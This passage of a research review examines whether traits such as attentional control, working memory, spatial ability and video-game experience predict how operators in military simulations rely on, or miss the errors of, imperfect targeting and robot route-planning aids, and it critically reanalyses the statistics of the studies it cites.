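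For the same reason, "harm" in this experiment means doing worse than with the other aid. Neither aid clearly made anyone do worse than having no aid. Low scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid did nearly as well as people with perfect cues in the earlier experiment, at least on the equal-weight figures, and the other groups benefited less.

Skill alone cannot easily explain why high scorers did worse than low scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid. A reluctance to follow alerts would explain it, but chance might too. Each participant used only one aid, so comparing the aids also means comparing different people. The five high scorers who had the miss-prone aid may have been better operators than the seven who had the false-alarm-prone aid.

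The results on the other tasks make this possibility harder to dismiss. Chen and Terrence take the similar pattern across tasks as a sign of a strong interaction. But the aid gave no cues for the robot task or the spoken questions, and a general difference in ability between the groups would produce the same pattern. If high scorers with the miss-prone aid were devoting extra attention to the gunner's screen, they should probably have done worse on the robot task, and they didn't. The pattern makes more sense for low scorers, since cues that save them search time leave more time for the robot.

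The experiment also provides evidence on only some of the errors that matter to a targeting crew, namely omission errors and too little compliance. The published results do not count shots fired at civilians or at empty ground after a false alert, so they provide no evidence on commission errors. A false alert in this simulator mainly wasted the gunner's time, because it gave only a direction and the gunner still had to see a target before firing. An aid that labels a vehicle "hostile" could mislead people in ways that this one could not.

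### Spatial ability and the preferred cue

Participants took three kinds of spatial ability test: mentally rotating cubes, finding patterns hidden among distracting lines, and orientation. Those with higher spatial ability found more hostile targets (F(1,16) = 6.311, p about 0.02), at 65% against 55% in a simple average of the three scenarios. Chen and Terrence report no interaction between spatial ability and the type of aid error, so this is evidence that spatial ability helps with the task, but not that it protects against an aid's mistakes.

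Spatial ability also predicted which cues people said they used. 41% said they relied mainly or entirely on the vibrations and 36% on the icons. People with higher spatial ability tended to prefer the vibrations (a correlation of 0.507), while those with lower ability tended to prefer the icons. The second experiment had shown a similar trend, although 65% of its participants relied mainly on vibration.

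Chen and Terrence suggest that people with high spatial ability can more easily tell direction from a vibration at the waist, leaving their eyes free for the scene. People who depend on the icon have to look away from the scene to read it, which may make them miss targets. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment gave everyone both kinds of cue, so it could not show that either one improved detection. The second experiment compared vibrations alone with vibrations plus icons, and Barnes and colleagues say both worked equally well for most people.

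The preference might still matter for design. Chen and Terrence propose, but did not test, drawing the visual cue onto the scene for people with low spatial ability, so that reading the cue and searching for the target no longer compete.

### Attention, or confidence in one's attention?

The questionnaire measures perceived attentional control, and people may be poor judges of their own attention. Derryberry and Reed found that high scorers were better at resisting interference in a laboratory task. Chen and Terrence mention a positive but somewhat weak relationship between scores and multitasking performance in their earlier experiments.

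More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Comparing Self-Report vs. Performance Measures of Attentional Control and Efficiency*, Khodami, Battaglini and colleagues (2024) gave 143 people the same questionnaire online, along with the Attention Network Test. In this test, people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it, sometimes after a warning cue. Questionnaire scores did not correlate significantly with any of the test's three measures, which are alertness, the direction of attention and the handling of conflicting information. Khodami and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant association between the questionnaire and objective measures of attentional control.

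The questionnaire could still help predict how gunners behave. Khodami and colleagues planned their sample to detect correlations of about 0.3, so they could have missed smaller ones. Their test scores people by subtracting one reaction time from another, which often gives unreliable scores for individuals. The test also captures little of what is involved in moving between two screens for 15 minutes, which the questionnaire's items on switching tasks come closer to describing.

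But if the questionnaire mostly reflects confidence, the interaction may not be due to skill at dividing attention. Barnes and colleagues describe the score as confidence in one's ability to focus attention, and such confidence could lead people to dismiss an unreliable aid whether or not they are good at dividing attention. A performance test of attention, like those armed services use in recruitment, might then miss the operators who ignore correct alerts. Chen and Terrence recommended that future work add performance-based measures of how well people shift attention.

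The division into high and low scorers adds to the uncertainty, because the cutoff came from 24 students at one university and might differ for trained gunners.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Several publications report this finding, but they all rely on the same experiment. Chen and Terrence (2009) published it in a journal as *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance*. Chen (2011) then summarized all three experiments in the series in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*. She concluded that spatial ability consistently predicted both targeting performance and preferred cue type, and that attentional control significantly affected how people interacted with unreliable automation. The whole series supported the conclusion about spatial ability, but only the third experiment had an unreliable aid,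 so the conclusion about attentional control depends on its 24 participants.

No direct replication of the interaction appears to have been published, including in 2025 and 2026. The nearest follow-up is *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, which also compared false-alarm-prone and miss-prone advice, but the advice came from an agent that planned routes for four robots.

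Another reason for caution is that the aids were right only 60% of the time. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, who found that aids below about 70% reliability were worse than no aid and that operators often ignored their alerts. Attentional control could matter less with a more reliable aid, because operators would have little reason to dismiss its alerts. It could instead matter more, because only operators who kept searching would catch the aid's rare misses.

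The participants also had only a few hours' experience of the job, and missing a target had no real consequences for them. Trained gunners may find it easier to divide their attention, in which case the questionnaire would be less able to distinguish between them. They might also follow a drill for checking alerts, whatever they think of their own ability.

A replication would need far more people. With the same basic design, it would need about 85 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 25 percentage points, the size in the unadjusted data, and about 340 if the true interaction were half as large. Testing each person with both aids and with no aid would reduce these numbers and show whether either aid worsened that person's performance. Recording when the gunner turned towards an alert would also show whether high scorers ignore the cues or follow them and fail to see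 the target.

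## Do working memory and vigilance predict who misses an aid's mistakes?

In some experiments, people with lower working-memory scores do worse when an aid gives wrong advice. There is much less evidence that they rely on the aid more. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period, also affects performance, but a long watch doesn't necessarily make operators defer to the aid more. In a two-hour simulation of drone surveillance, participants agreed with the aid less as time passed.

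### Why holding the evidence in mind should help

Suppose an operator sees a long gun barrel in a thermal image, and the aid then labels the vehicle "friendly truck". To notice the conflict, the operator has to remember the barrel while reading the label and compare it with what a truck looks like. If a radio call has made the operator forget the barrel, they can either look again, which takes time, or accept the label.

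The risk depends on how much of the job the aid does, which researchers call the degree of automation. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*, distinguishes aids that collect information from those that analyse it, recommend decisions or carry them out. Operators whose aid only lists distances still have to compare them, so they have the facts in mind. Operators whose aid recommends a single option can skip the comparison, but if the recommendation is wrong, they have to work the problem out from the beginning at short notice. This produces the "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation helps more when it is right and hurts more when it fails. People with less working memory should find the sudden extra work hardest.

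Long quiet watches should weaken whatever protection working memory gives. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* links a progressive decline in vigilance to the task of monitoring systems that rarely fail. People's minds also wander, which *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes as an unconscious shift of working memory from the task to unrelated thoughts. Naval crews who search the sea floor for threats face both problems, because their missions are long and software may highlight possible targets for them, as Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

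Working memory may help less with targets that the aid fails to flag. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* reports that working memory only weakly predicted whether people noticed an unexpected object in a static display, and did not predict whether they noticed one in a moving display. The comparison is loose because those participants had no reason to expect the object, whereas a sensor operator knows that targets may appear. Still, the results suggest that working memory could protect against commission errors but do little to prevent omission errors.

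### Working memory and the degree of automation

The most direct test is by Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2016), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*. They varied both the degree of automation and whether its advice was correct. Higher degrees of automation improved performance when the advice was correct and worsened it when the advice was wrong, especially for people with lower working memory. These people also trusted the automation more.

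Ordinary skill could explain part of this result, since people with more working memory may do the task better unaided. But skill alone should produce a similar gap between high and low scorers at every degree of automation, since the task is the same. The larger gap at higher degrees is some evidence that working memory affects how people cope with the aid's mistakes. It isn't conclusive, because a lower-degree aid may leave useful information on the screen even when part of its output is wrong.

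Studies of older adults, who tend to have less working memory, do not fit this account well. In one experiment with a military task, older adults with more working memory did better than their peers when the automation was right, but all the older adults did poorly when it was wrong. Textor followed this up with a taxi-dispatching task that had three degrees of automation and two levels of workload. Wrong automation harmed older and younger adults' performance about equally, and the lumberjack effect appeared only when workload was low. If a shortage of working memory caused the effect, high workload should have made it worse. However, age is a crude substitute for a working-memory score, since older people also differ from younger people in experience and caution.

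*Paying Attention to Trust* calls the findings on working memory and automation mixed. For example, working memory did not predict complacency in another targeting experiment with younger and older adults.

Researchers may also be measuring the wrong ability. In a typical working-memory test, people remember items while doing another task, so the score reflects both storage capacity and attention control. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors* that this mixture makes correlations between working memory and job performance hard to interpret. The review *The role of attention control in complex real world tasks* (2022) argues that attention control generally predicts behaviour better than working memory does. In most conditions of later experiments at Clemson University, attention control predicted accuracy with automation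 beyond what working memory predicted.

This research measured attention control with laboratory tests, so its results do not show that the questionnaire Chen and Terrence used with their gunners is valid. The results suggest that a working-memory score might predict failures to catch an aid's mistakes mainly because it partly measures attention.

### A gene variant in a simulated command task

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, studied working memory through genetics. The DBH gene affects an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both chemical messengers influence working memory in the front of the brain. The researchers expected people with less enzyme activity to be better at catching bad advice, because they should have more dopamine relative to norepinephrine.

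They tested the DNA of 795 people and selected 100 young adults. Fifty had two copies of the low-activity variant at each of two sites in the gene, and fifty had two copies of the high-activity variant at both.

Participants saw a map of three enemy units, several friendly units and a headquarters. They had 10 seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the right artillery unit to engage it, using rules about distance. An aid recommended a pairing, and participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances it was based on.

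Everyone did 50 trials without the aid, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with one that was right 80% of the time. The last block contained 40 wrong recommendations, far more per person than in most experiments of this kind. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Aid always right | 94.0 | 93.6 |
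| 80% aid, right advice | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 80% aid, wrong advice | 86.5 | 75.4 |

The groups differed substantially only when the advice was wrong. In those 40 trials, the low-activity group made about 5 mistakes on average and the high-activity group about 10. With wrong advice, the high-activity group scored 7 points lower than it did unaided, while the low-activity group scored slightly higher than it did unaided, perhaps because of practice. This is a trait-by-aid interaction, so general skill at the task cannot easily explain it.

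Both groups seldom opened the distance display when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the low-activity group opened the display more than twice as often as the other group. Nothing on the screen marked a recommendation as wrong, so these participants must often have noticed that something didn't fit before they clicked. A general habit of checking would have shown up on the correct recommendations too. One would expect this pattern if they were holding the map in mind and comparing it with the advice.

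The low-activity group also reported less trust in the 80% aid. Participants rated their trust after the block, so catching more errors may have lowered it.

### Why the genetic finding is hard to rely on

Parasuraman and colleagues favour working memory as the explanation because they had earlier linked the same gene to performance on a simple spatial memory task. However, they did not test working memory in these 100 people, and they concede that they cannot tell from their data whether it accounts for the difference.

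Some of the published statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports F(1,98) = 49.2 for the interaction between gene group and advice accuracy, but its separate tests for right and wrong advice imply that F could not be much above 20. The interaction would still be significant at that value, but weaker than reported.

A larger worry is that the effect seems too big. When the advice was wrong, the groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the gene accounted for about 12% of the variation between people. Comparing the two extreme genotypes exaggerates this share, but in large studies of complex behaviour, a single common variant usually explains well under 1% of the variation.

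Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true difference were 0.14 standard deviations, an experiment with 50 people per group would find a significant result only about one time in ten. The observed difference would have to be about 0.4 to reach significance, nearly three times the true one. When many laboratories test many genes and publish mostly the positive results, many of the published effects are overestimates. This is a large part of why single-gene findings on behaviour have so often failed to replicate.

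Research on related genes gives little reason to trust the association. Parasuraman and colleagues note that meta-analyses of COMT, another dopamine-related gene, found relatively weak and inconsistent links with working memory and similar abilities. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a review of dopamine and economic decisions, describes genetic effects that vary with sex, context and task. Ancestry could also produce a false association, because these variants are more common in some populations than in others, and the analysis did not adjust for ancestry.

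No direct replication appears to have been published, and Parasuraman and colleagues called for one, preferably with more people, before anyone used the gene for selection or training. The experiment's design is more useful than its genetic finding. The researchers measured each person's unaided skill, gave everyone many wrong recommendations and recorded who checked them. Repeating the experiment with working-memory and attention tests in place of the DNA test would show much more directly whether those abilities predict who misses an aid's mistakes.

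### Reliance, or performance after the failure?

Current evidence that working memory predicts performance after an aid fails is stronger than evidence that it predicts reliance on the aid. *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* reports an experiment with 85 people in which those with better working memory and sustained attention responded faster to automation failures. Their advantage was larger for a second failure, when people were still dealing with the first. Responding faster is valuable in a crew, but it does not measure reliance, because someone could rely on an aid completely and still recover quickly once something had plainly gone wrong.

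Evidence on reliance consists mostly of trust ratings, and these conflict. Rovira and colleagues found more trust among people with lower working memory. But Ku (2024), in *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust Recovery*, measured trust before, during and after a series of failures, and found that fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted how far trust recovered, while working memory did not. People with better attention control started out trusting the automation more, which does not fit the simple idea that more able people trust machines less.

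Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measures of behaviour. The checking data from the genetic experiment are closer to behaviour, and they suggest that the less susceptible people differed from the others in when they doubted the aid, but differed little in how often they checked good advice.

### What happened during a two-hour watch

Researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested the effect of time directly by having 131 students supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours. They deliberately kept the workload light.

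In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked tanks in an image as enemy targets, and the participant had 20 seconds to confirm or change its recommendation on whether to authorize a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The aid was right about 87% of the time for 67 participants and 60% for the other 64.

With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the strike task held fairly steady for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when participants could see that the mission was ending. With the more reliable aid, the decline was shorter and shallower. Performance held up better on an easier task, counting shapes on a map.

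On the strike task, participants agreed with the aid less over time, particularly with the less reliable version. The researchers had expected tired participants to save effort by accepting more of the aid's recommendations. They suggest that people may have treated evaluating the aid as an extra job and stopped doing it when they got tired.

When an operator's accuracy and agreement with an aid both fall, the operator must be rejecting more of the aid's correct recommendations, provided that each decision has two options and the aid's accuracy is constant. The lower agreement alone might look like less automation bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, the aid is right in 60. Early on, the operator accepts 50 of the 60 correct recommendations and 15 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 65 agreements and 75 correct answers. Later, the operator accepts only 40 correct recommendations and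 still accepts 15 wrong ones, so agreements fall to 55 and correct answers to 65.

Fatigue in this experiment probably led participants to reject correct advice more often during the periods when both measures were down. It is unclear whether fatigue also increased commission errors. Each participant saw only seven to nine strike decisions per 15 minutes, and the better aid gave only about one wrong recommendation in that time, so changes in an individual's commission errors are very hard to track.

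The experiment does little to predict who will struggle. Five standard personality traits predicted accuracy and agreement with the aid no better than chance, and the researchers did not test working memory. Participants who reported more distress after the session had left more images unexamined. They also tended to be less accurate on the strike task with the less reliable aid, but more accurate with the more reliable one. Distress did not predict agreement with the aid, and since participants reported it afterwards, doing badly may have caused some of it.

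### Naval and air-defence simulations

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, West Point and elsewhere have come closer to testing how individuals detect failures. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once under high and low workload. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, so a well-calibrated operator would watch the least reliable more closely than the most reliable. *Paying Attention to Trust* cites this work as early evidence of a link between attention control and performance. Such a link could reflect better monitoring of the automation or simply greater skill at handling several displays.

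Saqer (2015), in *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*, tried to separate the effects of working memory, simple short-term memory and controlled attention. Participants took tests of each, then defended airspace in a simulator with varying workload and automation while a device tracked their eyes. Simple short-term memory unexpectedly predicted performance on the main task, which is another reason to doubt that working-memory capacity itself is the ability that matters.

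Australian research has concentrated on how an operator's condition changes during a session. In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, people who knew more about the current situation performed better. Changes in a person's reported workload predicted how well that person did next, but changes in their awareness did not. No submarine-tracking experiment appears to have tested whether working-memory scores predict who catches an aid's failures.

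In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied automation failures in simulated air traffic control. Each of their 204 students supervised automation that missed six of 30 conflicts (potential collisions). Half the students had automation that resolved conflicts itself, and half had a version that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. Students with the highlighting version resolved the missed conflicts faster.

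Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students who were more tired than the others caught fewer of the conflicts the aid missed. Students also caught fewer when they were more tired, or had a heavier workload, than was usual for them. These results suggest that adaptive automation, which would change the aid's role as the operator's condition changed, might help.

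The predictors have differed between experiments, though. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 students, a rise in a person's trust led to slower responses to failures, and workload had no effect. In the 2025 experiment, students caught more failures when their trust rose. Each student faced only six failures, so catching one more or one fewer changes an individual's score by 17 percentage points. These data are therefore better suited to estimating the average effect of fatigue than to identifying which operators are most vulnerable to it.

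## Do spatial ability and video-game experience affect reliance, or only skill at the task?

In simulations of robot control, people with high spatial ability usually find more targets, and people who often play video games tend to keep better track of the mission. Most of this is evidence about skill, because the experiments seldom tested whether either characteristic changes what a person does when an aid is wrong. One Army experiment provides weak evidence of over-reliance. People with high spatial ability found fewer targets at the highest level of automation, but the automation did not help anyone look for targets.

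Spatial ability could still plausibly affect reliance. Suppose software recommends a new route for a ground robot. To check it, the operator has to match a map with north at the top to a camera view that faces south. An operator who finds this hard has more reason to accept the route unchecked than one who can do it in a few seconds. Video-game experience could lower reliance by making someone quicker at checking several displays, or raise it by making them more used to following the markers that a computer puts on a map.

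### What the tests and questionnaires measure

Spatial ability is measured with tests that have right and wrong answers. In the Cube Comparison Test, people have three minutes to decide whether the drawings in each of 21 pairs could show the same cube after a rotation. In the Guilford-Zimmerman Spatial Orientation test, they compare two pictures and work out how a motorboat's heading has changed. Later Army experiments used a computerized orientation test with 32 questions. Its score is the average response time divided by the number of correct answers, so it reflects speed as well as accuracy.

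The cube test and the computerized orientation test may not measure the same ability. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) gave both to 30 people in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*. Scores on the two tests were not significantly correlated, and only the orientation test predicted performance.

Measures of gaming are cruder because they rely on self-reports. Wright and colleagues asked how often participants played and which kinds of game. They classed 13 of the 30 as "frequent action gamers", meaning that they played daily or weekly and mostly chose fast games such as shooters, fighting games or racing games. Someone who started playing weekly last month therefore counts the same as someone who has played weekly for twenty years. A small study described in PsyPost's *Study finds no association between frequency of video game play and spatial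 abilities* had the same weakness. Its researchers asked how often people played but not for how long or for how many years, and they thought this might have hidden a real association.

### How gaming, spatial ability and sex overlap

People who play more video games often score higher on spatial tests, but perhaps only because people with good spatial ability enjoy the games more. *The neuropsychological profile of professional action video game players* cites a meta-analysis of 82 studies by Bediou and colleagues, which linked action games to better cognitive function, most robustly in spatial cognition, perception and deliberate control of attention. The paper also lists several studies with similar methods that found no benefit. Reviews of training experiments, in which non-players take up a game, disagree about whether spatial ability improves.

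Sex complicates this further, because men on average have played more of the relevant games. In a study of 3,280 players of an online tank-battle game, women earned fewer points per battle than men (Ratan, Shen and Williams, 2020, *Men Do Not Rule the World of Tanks*). According to PsyPost's *Women perform as well as men in spatial action video games* (2020), the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of battles each person had fought and the level of their tanks. This may overcorrect slightly, because players unlock higher-level tanks partly by playing well. Even so, the study shows how unequal practice can look like a difference between the sexes.

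The Army's experiments are too small to separate the effects of gaming, spatial ability and sex. Wright and colleagues tested 21 men and 9 women and reported that gaming, attentional control and both spatial scores were statistically independent of one another. But they had split participants into two groups on each score, and with 30 people such a test would usually miss a correlation of 0.45, about the size a larger study found between gaming and spatial ability. Another Army experiment had 25 men and only 3 women. Neither experiment adjusted its gaming results for sex or spatial ability, so an apparent effect of gaming could partly be an effect of either.

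### Does spatial ability explain why gamers plan better routes?

Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues, in *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience*, tried to separate spatial ability from video-game experience. They put 120 students into 60 two-person teams, in which one student operated a ground robot and the other an unmanned aircraft. The teams planned reconnaissance routes through a 1:35 scale model city. Some objectives were accessible only from the ground and others only from the air. Three raters counted how many objectives the correct vehicle reached.

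Students rated their video-game experience from 1 to 6 and took a spatial visualization test. The table gives the correlations for each role.

| | Ground-robot operators | Aircraft operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and spatial ability | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gaming and route success | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Spatial ability and route success | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Schuster and colleagues then predicted route success from gaming experience and spatial ability together. Among ground-robot operators, adding spatial ability reduced the standardized effect of gaming from 0.42 to 0.21, and the effect was no longer significant. They concluded that gaming improves spatial ability, which in turn improves route planning. Keebler, Schuster and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the study under the same title, *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience*.

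Spatial ability statistically accounts for about half of the link between gaming and planning good routes. The other half could be real too, since a sample of 60 can easily miss an effect of 0.21. The same correlations would appear if spatially able people were drawn to video games and would have planned good routes without playing them. Only an experiment that assigned people to play could distinguish these possibilities, and Schuster and colleagues recommended one.

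Neither spatial ability nor video-game experience significantly predicted the team's success for aircraft operators. Schuster and colleagues point out that no-fly zones limited the aircraft's routes and that its operator faced fewer spatial demands. This explanation is plausible, but the correlations for gaming in the two roles (0.42 and 0.19) don't differ significantly.

The study is about skill and has no direct bearing on automation bias, because the students planned the routes themselves, without software recommending one that they could accept or reject.

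### RoboLeader and the operator who clicks less

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida built RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots and proposes new routes when something blocks the old ones. The operator deals with RoboLeader instead of directing every robot, and can accept or change its plans.

In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) tested software of the same name with 30 people, who supervised four robots in one mission and eight in another. RoboLeader helped half of them plan the robots' routes, and the other half planned all the routes themselves. Everyone searched the robots' video for 10 armed insurgents and 10 roadside bombs, without any software to point them out.

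People with higher spatial ability found more insurgents (F(1,26) = 6.633) and more bombs (F(1,26) = 10.656). This advantage in detection did not differ significantly between people with and without RoboLeader, so it does not appear to depend on having RoboLeader's help.

A second result measures reliance more directly. To examine a robot's video properly, participants had to click on a small image to enlarge it. Those with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often, which Chen and colleagues called complacency. They reported an especially large drop among people with high spatial ability, who tended to click more than others when working without RoboLeader but not when working with it.

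There are several reasons to doubt that interpretation:

- RoboLeader planned routes and did not look for targets, so its silence gave no information about whether a target was present.
- Participants without RoboLeader had to notice for themselves when an event affected a robot's route, which may have given them another reason to open the video.
- Missions with RoboLeader were about 13% shorter, at 20.7 minutes against 23.8, which left less time for clicking.
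- People with RoboLeader found about as many targets as people without it, and the number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found.

Chen and colleagues also describe the difference by spatial ability, but they do not report a significant interaction between spatial ability and RoboLeader. At most, the clicks suggest that people search differently when software takes over another part of the job. They do not show that people with higher spatial ability accept more of an aid's mistakes.

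Women in the experiment also reported a much higher workload than men, averaging 77 to the men's 63 with eight robots. This comparison did not adjust for gaming, so men's greater practice with similar displays could explain some of the difference. Workload is relevant here because an overloaded operator has less time to check advice.

### Gamers chasing a truck

In the next experiment, reported in *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) had 28 people use four ground robots to trap a truck moving at about 3 miles an hour. Participants also watched the robots' video for insurgents. Each person did the task manually, with two kinds of partial help from RoboLeader, and with RoboLeader proposing complete routes.

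Without help, 63% of participants trapped the truck, against an average of 89% with help. Frequent gamers did better without help than infrequent gamers, at 70% against 43%, and Chen and colleagues report that the difference is significant. However, the percentages imply that 14 of 20 frequent gamers and 3 of 7 infrequent gamers succeeded, and comparing those two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.2. The published statistic matches a test of the seven infrequent gamers against a fixed success rate of 75%, which is a less useful comparison.

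Frequent gamers also had better situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening in the mission. To measure this, the simulation paused and the screen went blank while participants answered questions such as which routes had the most insurgents. Spatial ability and perceived attentional control did not significantly affect how well participants trapped the truck or found insurgents. Chen and colleagues suggest that a faster truck might have revealed an effect of spatial ability. For now, the result is an exception to the claim by Barnes and colleagues that people with higher spatial ability performed better in all the Army experiments they had reviewed up to 2008.

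If the gamers' advantage is real, it is again an advantage in skill, because it appeared when they had no help. The experiment did not test whether they were more or less likely than others to accept a bad route.

### When RoboLeader's advice was wrong

A third experiment did make RoboLeader fail. Its participants also managed four ground robots, with recommendations that were right either 60% or 90% of the time. For some participants, the errors were mostly false alarms, in which RoboLeader recommended unnecessary changes. For others, they were mostly misses, in which it recommended nothing when a robot's route had become unsafe. The researchers also varied how crowded the scene was by adding or removing friendly soldiers.

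*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* reports that the type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness. Chen, Barnes and Qu report that misses made it harder to find a safe route than false alarms did. This makes sense, because a miss, unlike a false alarm, doesn't prompt the operator to look at the map.

People with higher spatial ability did better at detecting targets and editing routes, the two tasks that needed the most visual scanning according to Chen, Barnes and Kenny's *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Wright and colleagues, citing a 2012 journal article by Chen and Barnes, report that people with higher spatial ability scanned the robots' video faster and that experienced gamers had better situation awareness.

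The route-editing result is the one in the RoboLeader series most relevant to automation bias. To correct a bad route, an operator has to notice that RoboLeader made a mistake or failed to give an alert, so good route editing may partly reflect resistance to its errors. But a person who reads maps and video quickly would also edit routes better with a perfect aid or no aid. Separating these explanations requires knowing whether the gap between operators with high and low spatial ability widened when RoboLeader was less reliable. Chen and colleagues describe the effect of spatial ability as a general advantage, which is what ordinary skill would produce.

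The results for attentional control do little to support the earlier gunner experiment, in which its effect seemed to depend on the type of error. Here, self-rated attentional control mainly affected the secondary tasks of answering communications and monitoring gauges, and RoboLeader gave no advice about those. Doing these tasks well while managing robots is a different skill from knowing when to doubt a recommendation.

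### The same people with and without a target aid

Chen, Drexler and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, tested an aid that looked for targets, whereas RoboLeader advised people on routes. Each of 64 students from the University of Central Florida and West Point operated a ground robot in four missions, two with aided target recognition and two without. In each pair, students steered the robot themselves in one mission and let it follow a planned route in the other.

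Students with higher spatial ability had better situation awareness overall (F(1,57) = 7.515). The aid's effect on awareness depended on both the student's spatial ability and how the robot moved (three-way interaction, F(1,57) = 5.242). A similar interaction appeared for threats students spotted along the route (F(1,57) = 4.616).

These interactions are better evidence than a general advantage would be, because they suggest that spatial ability changes how much people benefit from an aid. But the aid scanned each checkpoint and listed every target there, so students had no mistakes to catch. An operator might benefit more from a perfect aid and still be as vulnerable as anyone else to a faulty one. The two interactions are also only modestly significant, and three-way interactions in samples of this size often fail to replicate.

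### High spatial ability and the highest level of automation

In their experiment, Wright and colleagues gave RoboLeader a larger role in some missions than in others. Each participant acted as commander of a vehicle in a convoy that also included a ground robot and an unmanned aircraft. The commander had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, change the route when hazards appeared, and watch camera views for armed civilians and vehicles.

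In one mission, participants did everything themselves. In another, RoboLeader kept the vehicles properly spaced, but participants still planned the routes. In the third, it also proposed new routes, which participants could accept, reject or modify. Wright and colleagues varied which mission had which level of help.

| | No help | Spacing only | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
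| False reports of targets | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Rated workload | 69 | 55 | 47 |

People who scored low on the orientation test found more targets with each increase in help. High scorers improved with help on spacing, but did worse when RoboLeader also proposed routes, and ended up level with the low scorers. This interaction was significant (F(2,27) = 4.025, p = 0.030), but Wright and colleagues found no sign of it when they grouped the same people by the cube test (p = 0.88).

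Without RoboLeader's help, high scorers on the orientation test answered 84% of the situation-awareness questions correctly, and low scorers answered 57%. With it, low scorers did nearly as well as high scorers, who did not improve. *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) reports the same result from the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

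The improvement among low scorers is easy to explain without any change in reliance. Map work is hard for them, so having software do it frees more of their time and attention for other things. For high scorers, Wright and colleagues suggest complacency in one place and disengagement in another.

### Was the decline over-reliance, disengagement or chance?

Over-reliance is the least convincing explanation. RoboLeader never announced targets, so participants could not have missed one by relying on it to alert them. If high scorers had become over-reliant, they should have accepted poor routes, but Wright and colleagues did not test whether anyone did. The questionnaire results don't support over-reliance either, because ratings of RoboLeader's usability and trustworthiness did not correlate with target detection or with any of the personal characteristics.

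Disengagement is more plausible. A skilled operator with too little to do might get bored and watch the cameras less carefully, and rated workload was lowest at the highest level of help. This would be a problem in a working crew, but it would not be automation bias, because the operator would miss targets without having deferred to the software about them.

However, the eye-tracking data do not clearly support disengagement. Participants spent 36% of their time looking at the main forward camera both when RoboLeader handled only spacing and when it also proposed routes, and their time on the map hardly changed, at 19% and 18%. These averages for the whole sample could hide a change among high scorers, but Wright and colleagues found no significant effect of either spatial test on how often or how long participants fixed their gaze. High scorers also maintained better situation awareness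 than low scorers, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest in the mission.

Wright and colleagues base part of their case for disengagement on pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. Pupils shrank as RoboLeader did more, apparently mainly in people with high perceived attentional control, but the difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.106). Attentional control was also unrelated to spatial ability in this sample, so this difference does little to explain why people with high spatial ability missed targets.

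Wright and colleagues give too little weight to chance. Across all 30 participants, detection fell by only 1.8 percentage points when RoboLeader began to propose routes. The two groups were the same size and low scorers improved slightly, so detection among high scorers must have fallen by a little more than 3.6 points. With at most 30 targets in a mission, that is probably one or two more missed targets per person.

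A loss of this size among 15 people could easily be noise. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 to 14 points. If a person's scores in the two missions correlated at about 0.5, the average change for 15 people would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, and a drop of 5 or 6 points would not be statistically significant. The published interaction does not establish that the decline is real, because it could reflect any difference in pattern across the three levels of help, including the high scorers' larger initial gain. Wright and colleagues report no separate test of the decline.

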